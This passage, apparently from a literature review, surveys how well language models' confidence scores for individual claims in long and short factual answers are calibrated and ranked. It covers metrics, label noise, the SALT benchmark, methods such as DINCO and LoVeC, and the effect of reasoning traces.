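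This odd result comes from averaging the error across levels. Suppose correctness is spread evenly over six levels, and a scorer always gives the lowest level a probability of 1 and the others 0. Its error is 5/6 for the lowest level but only 1/6 for each of the other five, so the weighted average is 0.28.

ECE-M also ignores the distance between scores, so it penalizes confusing a 4 with a 5 as much as confusing a 0 with a 5. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between expected confidence and expected correctness. Their third measure, selective F1, tests how well the confidence picks out answers above a chosen standard, but it can be high even when confidence is poorly calibrated. On news summaries, most of which were good, one method had a selective F1 of 0.906 despite an ECE-M of 0.785, because accepting nearly every summary was enough to score well.

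Later work often uses rank correlation, which measures only whether sentences with higher confidence tend to be more accurate. It is used in place of AUROC when labels are not simply true or false. *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports it along with ECE-M and the Brier score, and its baselines include something very close to Model A. On questions about entities that people had asked chatbots about, an untrained Llama-3-8B had an ECE-M of 0.060, a Brier score of 0.108 and a rank correlation of only 0.09. A method based on agreement between samples had a rank correlation of 0.57, but a worse ECE-M (0.215) and Brier score (0.145). Even the Brier score here favours the model that can barely rank its sentences, which is the outcome Liu and Wang worry about.

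### When two methods write different claims

Models can be compared fairly on any of these measures only if they have scored the same material. In long answers they usually haven't, because each model writes its own text.

Suppose Model B stops making the three claims it would have scored 0.6, while the other seven keep their scores and labels. ECE improves from 0.11 to 0.04 and the Brier score from 0.175 to 0.124, but AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.5, which is chance level, because the remaining claims all have the same score. Any method that trains a model to write safer answers or filters out doubtful claims can shift its calibration figures in this way.

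Differences in claim extraction make CURE harder to compare with the baselines. Liu and Wang score CURE on the list of claims it produces, but for the baselines they use VeriScore to extract claims from ordinary prose. The two sets of claims can differ in difficulty and in how much each claim contains.

Zhang and colleagues designed two tests of sentence-level confidence. In *free-form tagging*, the model writes its own answer and puts a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. This is how someone would use the method in practice, but different models are scored on different sentences. In *iterative tagging*, every method scores the same text, written by a base model. The scoring model sees the question, the earlier sentences with the scores it gave them, and the next sentence to score.

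Measured calibration depends on the test. The version of LoVeC that Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO had an ECE-M of 0.042 on fixed biographies and 0.111 on biographies it wrote itself.

Iterative tagging removes differences in content and would allow a clean test of reasoning, in which the same model could score the same sentences with and without a written trace. But a model may be scoring sentences it would never have written, which is closer to fact-checking than to judging its own knowledge. The scores also depend on each other. When the researchers hid the earlier scores, the rank correlation of the GRPO-trained model fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

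### What wrong labels do

Verifiers make mistakes, and Amit and colleagues worked out what this does to AUROC. If a share r of the labels is wrong at random, and about half the claims are true, then

measured AUROC ≈ A − r(2A − 1),

where A is the AUROC with correct labels. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect ranking measures 0.90, and Model B's 0.76 would measure about 0.71. Chance stays at 0.5. Random errors therefore shrink the differences between methods, and they hurt the best methods most. VeriScore disagreed with the annotators on 16% of claims in the audit by Amatya and colleagues. At that rate a real advantage of 0.10 in AUROC would show up as about 0.07.

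Labeling errors also distort measured calibration. If 90% of a group of claims are true and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, only 82% of the claims will be labeled "supported". A model that correctly gave each claim a confidence of 0.9 will then look overconfident by 8 points. If only 10% of the claims are true, 18% will be labeled "supported", so a correct confidence of 0.1 will look too low.

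Label errors can distort AUROC more when they aren't random. Amit and colleagues show that if 10% of labels are wrong and the errors fall on the worst possible claims, AUROC can move by as much as 0.2, whatever its starting value. They also warn about label errors that share a bias with the confidence scores. For example, a verifier may reject true claims about obscure people because it finds little evidence, and a model may give the same claims low scores because its training data contained little about those people. The low scores would then appear to identify false claims correctly, which would inflate AUROC.

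Papers in this literature tend to check their labels on small samples. *Atomic Calibration* checked 30 samples and found that 6.4% of the claims were badly split or wrongly labelled. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators rate 312 sentences. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the annotators' average, nearly as high as the 0.91 between the two annotators.

### SALT: long answers with known labels

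SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), a benchmark that Amit and colleagues presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, uses no verifiers because its tasks have long answers that a program can work out in advance. The six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing Kronecker products (another way of combining two matrices), predicting the output of Python code, deducing which logical variables are true, writing the complement of a DNA sequence, and listing in order all the words of one kind in a passage.

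The answers split naturally into small units, which the paper calls atoms, and larger units called lines. In a matrix, for example, each entry is an atom and each row is a line. An atom is correct only if it exactly matches the atom at the same position in the correct answer. The 1,748 problems contain 54,797 atoms, and because a program generates the problems, no model can have trained on them. Although the rules are easy, models got only 37.8% of the DNA atoms right on average.

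The study covered 55 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Most of the confidence scores came from the probabilities of the words in the final answer. These probability-based scores did better on calibration and ranking than scores the models wrote out themselves.

Within a single answer, where ranking matters most, many models ranked atoms weakly, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, so some did no better than chance. They ranked whole lines significantly better, while calibration changed much less between the two levels. A model's confidence may therefore help identify a risky row of a matrix but not the wrong entry in that row.

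Strict matching may cause part of this weakness. If a model skips one word in a list, every later word is in the wrong position and counts as an error, even though the model had good reason to be confident in it. Accuracy rose when the researchers aligned the two sequences first, particularly on the logic task.

SALT also shows that the after-the-fact score adjustment that lowered ECE most made ranking worse. It replaced each score with the accuracy of its bin on held-out examples. Unlike Platt scaling, binning gives many claims the same score and can reverse the order of two bins. Without any adjustment, the ECE of the average word probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of the answer to above 0.5 near the end.

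The most direct evidence on reasoning comes from pairs of models that differ only in whether their developers trained them to reason. The reasoning versions were far more accurate and had lower ECE, but they were worse at ranking. The size of the drop is unclear because the paper's main text gives a relative fall in AUROC of 23.3%, while its appendix gives median falls of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for ordinary models told to think step by step, and 11.6% for reasoning models also given that instruction.

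Amit and colleagues then tested whether reasoning models had lower ECE only because they were more accurate, which seems to be the case. The reasoning models' ECE was 0.082 lower overall, but after controlling for accuracy it was 0.005 higher, a difference that could easily have been zero. This is good evidence that a better ECE doesn't have to mean better self-knowledge. It isn't conclusive, because the analysis assumed that ECE changes steadily with accuracy, but in the same data the relationship reversed above 60% accuracy, where more accurate models had higher ECE.

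It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to biographies, because a model can work out every answer in SALT from the prompt but has to write a biography from memory. Most of the scores were word probabilities taken after the trace, so the fall in ranking may partly be the effect Welch and colleagues found, in which a trace makes the words of its own conclusion easy to predict, whether or not that conclusion is correct.

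## Confidence scores given without reasoning

If reasoning helps a model judge its claims, the scores it gives after reasoning should be better than those it would give without reasoning. Most studies of long answers use four kinds of direct score as baselines, which differ in what they require from the model and how much computation they take.

### Four direct scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it assigns each one a probability as it writes. The cheapest confidence score for a claim is an average of those probabilities. Abbasli and colleagues use the geometric mean over the claim's n tokens:

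score(claim) = exp((1/n) Σ_t log p_t).

Averaging can hide the model's doubt about a single token. Suppose "She received her doctorate from Leipzig in 1902" is ten tokens long, and the model gives the year a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.95. The score is 0.76, which looks fairly safe even though the model was very unsure of the year. The probabilities also depend on wording, because the total is split among the different ways of phrasing a true claim.

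LitCab, a 2024 method, corrects the model's probabilities. According to Abbasli and colleagues, it adds one small layer on top of the model's raw scores for each possible next token, and trains that layer to score correct answers above incorrect ones by a set margin. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole model, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

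Agreement across samples needs only text. A claim gets a high score if the model's other answers to the same prompt also make it. To check this, researchers often use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, call the simplest version claim-response entailment. With m extra answers y_1 to y_m,

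score(claim) = (1/m) Σ_j P(y_j entails the claim).

LUQ, the usual baseline for long answers, scores whole sentences and replaces the probability of entailment with P(entails) / (P(entails) + P(contradicts)). The two formulas can give very different scores when a sample doesn't mention the claim. If a sampled biography leaves out the chemist's prize, the NLI model might estimate a probability of 0.04 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.95 for neither. Claim-response entailment scores that sample 0.04, but LUQ scores it 0.80.

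The third approach is to ask the model about each claim in a second call. The prompt asks whether the claim is correct and allows only "Yes" or "No". The score, known as P(True), comes from the probabilities of those two words:

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The last is verbalized confidence. Bouchard and colleagues offered six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". Zhang and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 10.

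The table gives approximate costs for an answer with 25 claims, on top of writing the answer and splitting it into claims.

| Score | Access needed | Extra model calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | Reflects wording as well as truth |
| Agreement, ten samples | Text only | 10 full answers | Samples can share the same error |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 25 short calls | The model tends to accept what it is shown |
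| Stated confidence | Text only | 25 short calls, or none if written with the answer | Scores bunch together and depend on the prompt |

### How they compare on long answers

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, in February 2026. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, though newer models have since overtaken all five. The prompts asked for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model answered every prompt once, then ten more times for the agreement scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. GPT-4o agreed with 89–92% of its labels on a balanced sample of claims.

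The study also tested two more elaborate forms of agreement. Graph-based scoring splits every sampled answer into claims, merges the duplicates, and links each claim to the answers that entail it. A claim's score depends on how central it is in the resulting network. Question-based scoring turns each claim into a question and measures how consistently the model answers it. These are the results on biographies, with the best version of graph-based scoring for each model:

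| Model | Entailment AUROC | Graph AUROC | Stated AUROC | Entailment ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Graph-based scoring performed slightly better but needs about three times as many extra calls. Claim-response entailment had the best AUROC, or came within 0.01 of it, for every model on both sets of prompts, so Bouchard and colleagues recommend it as the default. Five samples are usually enough, since further ones typically added less than 0.01.

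Entailment also ranked claims better than LUQ's formula in all ten combinations of model and prompt set. This is probably because a claim's absence from the other answers is evidence against it. If ten other biographies of the chemist leave out a prize, the prize may well be made up.

Question-based scoring needed about 175 extra calls for 25 claims and still did badly, because a question made from a small claim can have several correct answers. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the natural question is what her profession was, but she was also a comedian, a writer and a presenter, so the model can give a different correct answer each time.

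Stated confidence ranked claims poorly, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.69 over the ten combinations. Its calibration varied much more, with an ECE from 0.06 to 0.28. The 0.06 came from Llama 4 Maverick on the science and geography prompts, and no other claim-level method did as well for that model. But even these scores were of little use for finding errors. Their Brier score was 0.19, about what the model would have got by giving every claim a confidence of 73%, its average accuracy.

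Some of the stated scores may also have involved reasoning, because the two Gemini models reason by default, even though the prompt asked only for a phrase. Their stated scores had the worst ECE on both sets of prompts. This is at most weak evidence against reasoning, since the models differ in many other ways and the study didn't vary how much they reasoned.

Token probabilities were used only to score whole answers. On biographies, the correlation between that score and the share of true claims was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini result could be another case of the effect Welch and colleagues described, where a reasoning trace makes the words that follow easy to predict.

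### When stating a number works better than sampling

A smaller study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026), found the opposite ranking. The researchers gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and dropped one whose answer was in dispute. The models stated a confidence with each answer. The researchers also collected P(True) in a second call and measured agreement with three more sampled answers.

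| Score | DeepSeek Flash AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement, three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Some of the gap comes from how the study measured agreement. Three samples allow only four scores, so many answers tie. The matching rule compared text instead of meaning, so a correct answer in different words could count as disagreement. Still, all three samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight. Better matching wouldn't help with those, because the model repeated the same mistake each time.

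The stated scores look impressive, but the comparison rests on only seventeen errors between two models. The scores also depended on the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in two other equivalent ways, such as the probability of being wrong, the average score changed by 0.04 to 0.08, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. An improvement of a few points after adding reasoning to a prompt could therefore come from the new wording rather than the reasoning.

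For the long-answer part of the study, DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the scores and labelled 20 of them contradicted. The researchers reviewed those 20 labels by hand and overturned 15, which left 83 claims supported, five contradicted and 12 with too little evidence to decide.

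Average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.884. Only five claims were contradicted, so each has a fifth of the weight in the AUROC, and the figure could easily have been quite different. One of the five had a confidence of at least 0.9. The model could also choose five facts it knew well, which is easier than scoring every claim in a full biography.

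### Rescaling the scores afterwards

Overconfident scores can still be useful if they rank claims well, because simple arithmetic can lower them without changing the ranking. Platt scaling does this, as does the other common method, temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant T chosen using labelled examples. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67.

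Abbasli and colleagues tested both kinds of scaling in August 2026, along with a claim-level method of their own. It mixes two signals:

confidence = α · (share of sampled answers that make the claim) + (1 − α) · (the model's own score for the claim).

The researchers chose α separately for each model and rescaled the result. In the paper's results table, ECE on trivia questions fell for Qwen2.5-7B (from 0.310 to 0.126) and GPT-4o (from 0.090 to 0.006), but rose for Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.046 to 0.200) and Mistral-7B (from 0.044 to 0.123). This contradicts the paper's claim that ECE was much lower than the unadjusted baseline for every model. Although GPT-4o's ECE improved, its AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623 and its Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.208.

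Platt scaling wasn't reliable either. It worked well for Llama and Mistral but raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.090 to 0.232. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, GPT-4o confidently made false claims and the claim-level method reproduced that confidence, giving an ECE of 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling.

Neither dataset asks for long answers, so these results are only limited evidence about biographies. Still, a reasoning method that improves only ECE should at least beat a rescaled version of the direct score.

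### DINCO: scoring the rival claims too

Models often accept claims they have little information about. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the hypothetical example of a model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan. It might assign 60% confidence to his being born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990, although the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. They call this tendency suggestibility, and suspect that including a claim in the prompt makes the model more likely to accept it.

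In one test, Qwen3-8B judged up to ten different answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time. If only one answer to a question can be right, the P(True) scores for its answers should add up to no more than 1. The total was often higher than that, and it was higher on average for the questions the model got wrong.

Their method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), uses that total to correct the score. For a claim in a biography it works as follows:

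1. The model writes several false but plausible alternatives to the claim, such as other years for the doctorate.
2. The model gives a P(True) for the original claim and for each alternative, in separate calls.
3. An NLI model reduces the weight of any alternative that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original.
4. DINCO divides the original claim's P(True) by the weighted total, or by 1 if the total is smaller.
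5. It averages the result with the claim's agreement score across sampled biographies.

In symbols, with f for P(True), c₀ for the original claim, and u and k for the weights for uniqueness and contradiction, steps 3 and 4 are

normalized score = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ_c f(c) · u(c) · k(c)).

Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.9 to "her doctorate was in 1902", but 0.8 to 1904 and 0.7 to 1899. Dividing 0.9 by the total of 2.4 gives a normalized score of 0.38. If the model gives 0.95 to her birthplace and a total of 0.08 to the alternatives, the score only falls to 0.92. This calculation assumes that suggestibility inflates the scores of all the rival claims by about the same factor.

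The separate calls matter because a model given all the alternatives in one prompt can make the numbers add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency. On the trivia questions, asking Qwen3-8B for ten guesses with probabilities in one prompt gave an ECE of 0.341, compared with 0.097 for DINCO.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin then had two small models write biographies of 183 people. Agreement used ten sampled biographies, while DINCO used five samples and five alternatives per claim.

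| Score | Qwen3-8B: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Gemma-3-4B: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.625 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.683 |
| Agreement | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.771 | 0.197 | 0.233 | 0.787 |
| Normalized P(True) | 0.191 | 0.263 | 0.681 | 0.123 | 0.230 | 0.726 |
| DINCO | 0.076 | 0.202 | 0.767 | 0.172 | 0.210 | 0.793 |

Normalizing P(True) cut its ECE by more than half for both models and also improved its ranking of claims, which rescaling alone can't do. The full method, DINCO, averages the normalized score with agreement. It ranked claims about as well as agreement alone, so its advantage over agreement is mostly in calibration. For Qwen3-8B, DINCO had a much lower ECE than either score, probably because one tended to be too high where the other was too low. For Gemma-3-4B, the normalized score alone was better calibrated than DINCO.

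A reasoning trace may help by bringing up rival answers, as in Yoon and colleagues' example. DINCO gets some of that benefit without a trace by having the model judge the rival answers separately. Methods that reason about each claim should therefore be compared with DINCO, especially since a long trace for every claim also uses a lot of computation.

### LoVeC: training a model to tag its sentences

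None of the results so far required training the model that wrote the answer. LoVeC (Long-form Verbalized Confidence), which Zhang and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026, trains that model to give better confidence scores. The model adds a tag from 0 to 10 after each sentence, with no reasoning in between. LoVeC allows false sentences as long as their tags are low.

The training questions asked about topics people had mentioned to chatbots. A fact-checking model read evidence about each topic and rated every sentence in the answers from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues first used SFT on answers tagged with these ratings, mainly to teach the format. They then trained separate versions with GRPO and DPO, and a comparison version with more SFT.

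In the GRPO version, with f for a sentence's rating and c for its tag, both divided by 10, the main part of the reward for an answer of n sentences is

r = λ · (1/n) Σ_i [1 + (f_i log c_i + (1 − f_i) log(1 − c_i)) / R_max],

where λ and R_max are constants that set the scale. The log terms penalize a tag for being far from the rating. On a completely true sentence, a tag of 9 costs 0.11, a 5 costs 0.69 and a 1 costs 2.30. A 9 on a completely false sentence also costs 2.30, while a 10 costs 13.8, six times as much. (The code caps confidence just below 1, or the cost would be infinite.) For a sentence rated 7, the best tag is 7, because the log reward is a proper scoring rule.

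The reward formula clearly affected calibration. On test questions like those in training, the log reward gave an ECE-M (the version of ECE for partly correct text) of 0.025, compared with 0.087 for a reward based on the squared gap between tag and rating and 0.108 for one based on the absolute gap. The actual code also adds a small bonus for accuracy and raises the reward to the power of 1.5. For a claim with an 80% chance of being true, the power alone would move the best score from 0.80 to about 0.82, too little to change a whole-number tag.

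The DPO version instead learns from pairs of answers that contain the same sentences but different tags. The preferred answer's tags are the fact-checker's ratings, and the rejected answer's tags are random wrong numbers. GPT-4o supplied the ratings for DPO, but using it throughout GRPO training would have been too expensive, so a frozen copy of the starting model rated the answers there. GPT-4o also labelled the test answers, which gives DPO an advantage over GRPO because it could learn GPT-4o's quirks as a fact-checker. The advantage seems small, since DPO's Brier score on the in-domain test worsened only from 0.060 to 0.072 when Llama-3-8B supplied the ratings instead.

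Zhang and colleagues then tested the methods on biographies, which weren't part of the training data. These are the results for iterative tagging on text written by the untrained Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Brier | ECE-M | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, no training | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.108 |
| P(True), no training | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.173 |
| P(True), fine-tuned | 0.152 | 0.217 | 0.398 |
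| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| LoVeC, SFT only | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.647 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

Compared with confidence scores stated by the untrained model, GRPO cut the Brier score by 60% and raised the rank correlation from 0.108 to 0.647. Most of the gain in ranking came from SFT, which raised the correlation to 0.560 but barely changed ECE-M. Nearly all the improvement in calibration came from GRPO or DPO.

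The models' probabilities for each possible tag suggest why. After a false sentence about the AI system MiniGPT4, the SFT model's most likely tag was 0, but its second most likely was 10, as if the numbers were unrelated labels. The GRPO model had learned that nearby numbers mean similar things, and its most likely tags were 2, 3, 4 and 5.

LUQ's rank correlation, 0.638, was almost the same as that of the trained models. Its calibration was far worse, but its scores come straight from an NLI model, with no adjustment to match the facts. Temperature or Platt scaling on the same labelled data might have closed much of that gap, but the comparison doesn't include a scaled version. LoVeC's clearest advantage over LUQ is speed. On 792 test questions with Gemma-2-9B, it ran about 20 times faster because it didn't have to generate and compare extra answers.

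Averaging LUQ's score with the DPO model's raised the rank correlation on biographies from 0.674 to 0.725 when the model tagged its own text, so agreement contains information that the tags don't. But averaging also worsened ECE-M from 0.061 to 0.180.

The results are less consistent on other data. For Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies, the GRPO version had an ECE-M of 0.181, worse than LUQ's 0.151. On short trivia questions, the two Llama-based versions had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 for agreement. Training didn't make the model's answers safer or shorter. On the in-domain test, average accuracy was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after GRPO, and length barely changed.

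In one answer about *Daubert*, a 1993 US Supreme Court case on expert testimony, the DPO model claimed that the ruling made a panel of scientific advisors responsible for evaluating expert evidence, and gave the sentence a confidence score of 8. Three sentences later, it correctly said that this was the trial judge's job, and gave that sentence a 10. A model that compared the two sentences would have had a good chance of noticing the conflict, but LoVeC includes no step for this comparison.

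Zhang and colleagues' results show how much training can change without reasoning, but not how much reasoning would add, because they didn't test a version of LoVeC that reasons before each tag. A method that trains a model to reason about its claims should therefore have to outperform both the untrained model and a model trained on the same labels to give its scores immediately.

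## What reasoning does to confidence on short factual questions

In long answers, a method can seem to improve a model's confidence scores when it has only changed which claims the model writes. Short factual questions avoid most of this problem because every method answers the same questions, and each question has one accepted answer. Grading is also simpler, because nobody has to split the text into claims or search for evidence. Reasoning barely changes how many questions the model gets right, so if the confidence scores improve when it reasons, better answers are unlikely to be the cause.

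The first results were discouraging. In 2023 most models reasoned at length only when a prompt told them to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ChatGPT and concluded that it didn't noticeably help. ECE fell from 0.131 to 0.110 on the trivia set TriviaQA and from 0.340 to 0.323 on science questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also found that ECE fell, but mostly because the models got more answers right while their confidence scores stayed between 80% and 100%. On one set of maths problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%, so its ECE was only 0.064 even though the scores couldn't show which answers were wrong.

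### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model had to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and then choose one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The ordinary models therefore reasoned too, but the reasoning models produced longer traces, in which they often tried other answers and went back over earlier steps.

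Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons, which covered six models and six sets of questions. Their full tables seem to show 32, because one reasoning model had a slightly worse ECE on a set of maths questions. The exceptions were all on multiple-choice tests. The reasoning model did better in every comparison on the two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA.

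The table leaves out two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. The paper prints identical figures for both in its main results, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
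| OR1-Preview | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.470 | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 (ordinary) | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (ordinary) | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

The NonambigQA results are the most persuasive. All four reasoning models had lower ECE than their counterparts despite being less accurate, and lower accuracy would normally raise an overconfident model's ECE. On SALT, the benchmark of computed answers, by contrast, higher accuracy seemed to explain the reasoning models' whole ECE advantage.

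The improvement also depends on how the model states its confidence. Yoon and colleagues repeated the test with phrases alone and with a plain number. These are the TriviaQA results for Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen, with the ordinary model first in each pair:

| How the model states confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten phrases with probability ranges | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Ten phrases alone | 0.099 → 0.059 | 0.756 → 0.762 |
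| A plain number | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |

When the models expressed confidence in phrases, the reasoning model was much better calibrated but ranked its answers only slightly better. This small gain in ranking disappeared when R1-Distill-Qwen ran with its recommended random sampling, which gave an AUROC of 0.767. When the models gave a plain number, calibration barely changed, but ranking improved considerably. For the GLM pair on NonambigQA, the reasoning model had a worse ECE with plain numbers (0.306 versus 0.217) but a better AUROC (0.784 versus 0.702). So reasoning models have better confidence scores on these questions, but whether the gain is in calibration or in discrimination depends partly on the response scale.

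### Which part of the trace matters

To find out when the scores improve, Yoon and colleagues stopped each model at eleven points, from before the first word of reasoning to the end, and asked for an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' Brier scores on NonambigQA, where lower is better, fell steadily as they reasoned. The ordinary models had their best Brier scores before any reasoning, which fits the disappointing results from 2023.

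Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and had the model answer again from what was left. GPT-4.1 did most of the editing, and the researchers checked 100 examples of each kind by hand. Accuracy stayed between 0.72 and 0.73 with every version of the trace, and was 0.70 with none. These are the other results on TriviaQA:

| What the model had before it answered | ECE | AUROC |
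|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No reasoning about its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| No hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without the alternatives and the backtracking, the model was as badly calibrated as with no trace, so reasoning about the question mattered far more for calibration than reasoning about confidence. The evidence on ranking is less clear, since removing the reasoning about confidence lowered AUROC on NonambigQA from 0.749 to 0.718, while removing the alternatives lowered it to 0.728.

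Hedges mostly affected how high the confidence scores were. Without them, the model gave nearly every TriviaQA answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. This made it overconfident, but AUROC rose because the 95% answers were generally right and the 65% answers were generally wrong.

However, the model wouldn't have written the edited trace itself. With the alternatives removed, only the arguments for the final answer remain, and a one-sided case is likely to make any reader more confident. The experiment shows that the score depends on whether rival answers appear in the text, but not that the model would have become overconfident if it had never thought of them.

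To test whether training explains the gains, Yoon and colleagues gave the ordinary models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had them reason in the same way. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. ECE fell less for the other two models (from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5), but their AUROC rose by 0.07 and 0.09. No model's accuracy changed by more than two percentage points.

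This is the best evidence so far that reasoning itself can improve confidence scores, because the models had no extra training. But Yoon and colleagues tested the three examples only against no examples. Seeing any worked answers might have helped the models use the scale sensibly, so three examples of plain, one-directional reasoning would have been a useful control.

### Reasoning as a search for alternatives

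Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, compare two explanations for why digressions about the question would improve a confidence score. In the first, the model has an internal measure of its certainty and can report it directly. In the second, which they call self-sampling, the model has no such measure and has to estimate its uncertainty by generating possible answers.

Suppose someone asks a model ten separate times when the chemist received her doctorate, and it answers 1902 five times, 1904 three times and 1899 twice. The spread of answers shows that the model is unsure. If the self-sampling explanation is right, a model that reasons before answering considers several candidate answers in a single response. It writes "1902", then "or was it 1904, when her supervisor arrived?", and its final confidence score reflects how many plausible alternatives came up.

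Podolak and Verma tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen, one of the models in Yoon and colleagues' study, with 270 questions, about half of them factual. They controlled the length of the trace by cutting it off at a set number of tokens, or by adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish early. For comparison, they also sampled ten short answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and computed how widely they were spread, a measure called semantic entropy. These are the results on the factual questions:

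| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

About 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy but made the model's confidence much better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, close to the result from repeated sampling with similar compute. Podolak and Verma describe this as better calibration, but they measured only AUROC, which reflects ranking. Across all 270 questions, average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, so the model remained very overconfident.

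They also checked whether the trace contained the information behind the score. GPT-4o-mini read each trace, listed the answers in it, and predicted which one R1-Distill-Qwen would give. The less certain the prediction, the lower the confidence score assigned to the answer. On traces of about 3,400 tokens, the scores from GPT-4o-mini's predictions had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for R1-Distill-Qwen's own scores.

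This close match is weaker evidence than it seems. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.57, so they were about equally reliable but often differed on individual questions. The reader was also instructed to add the correct answer to its list of options. This could add a new option only when the model was wrong, which may have given the reader a hint.

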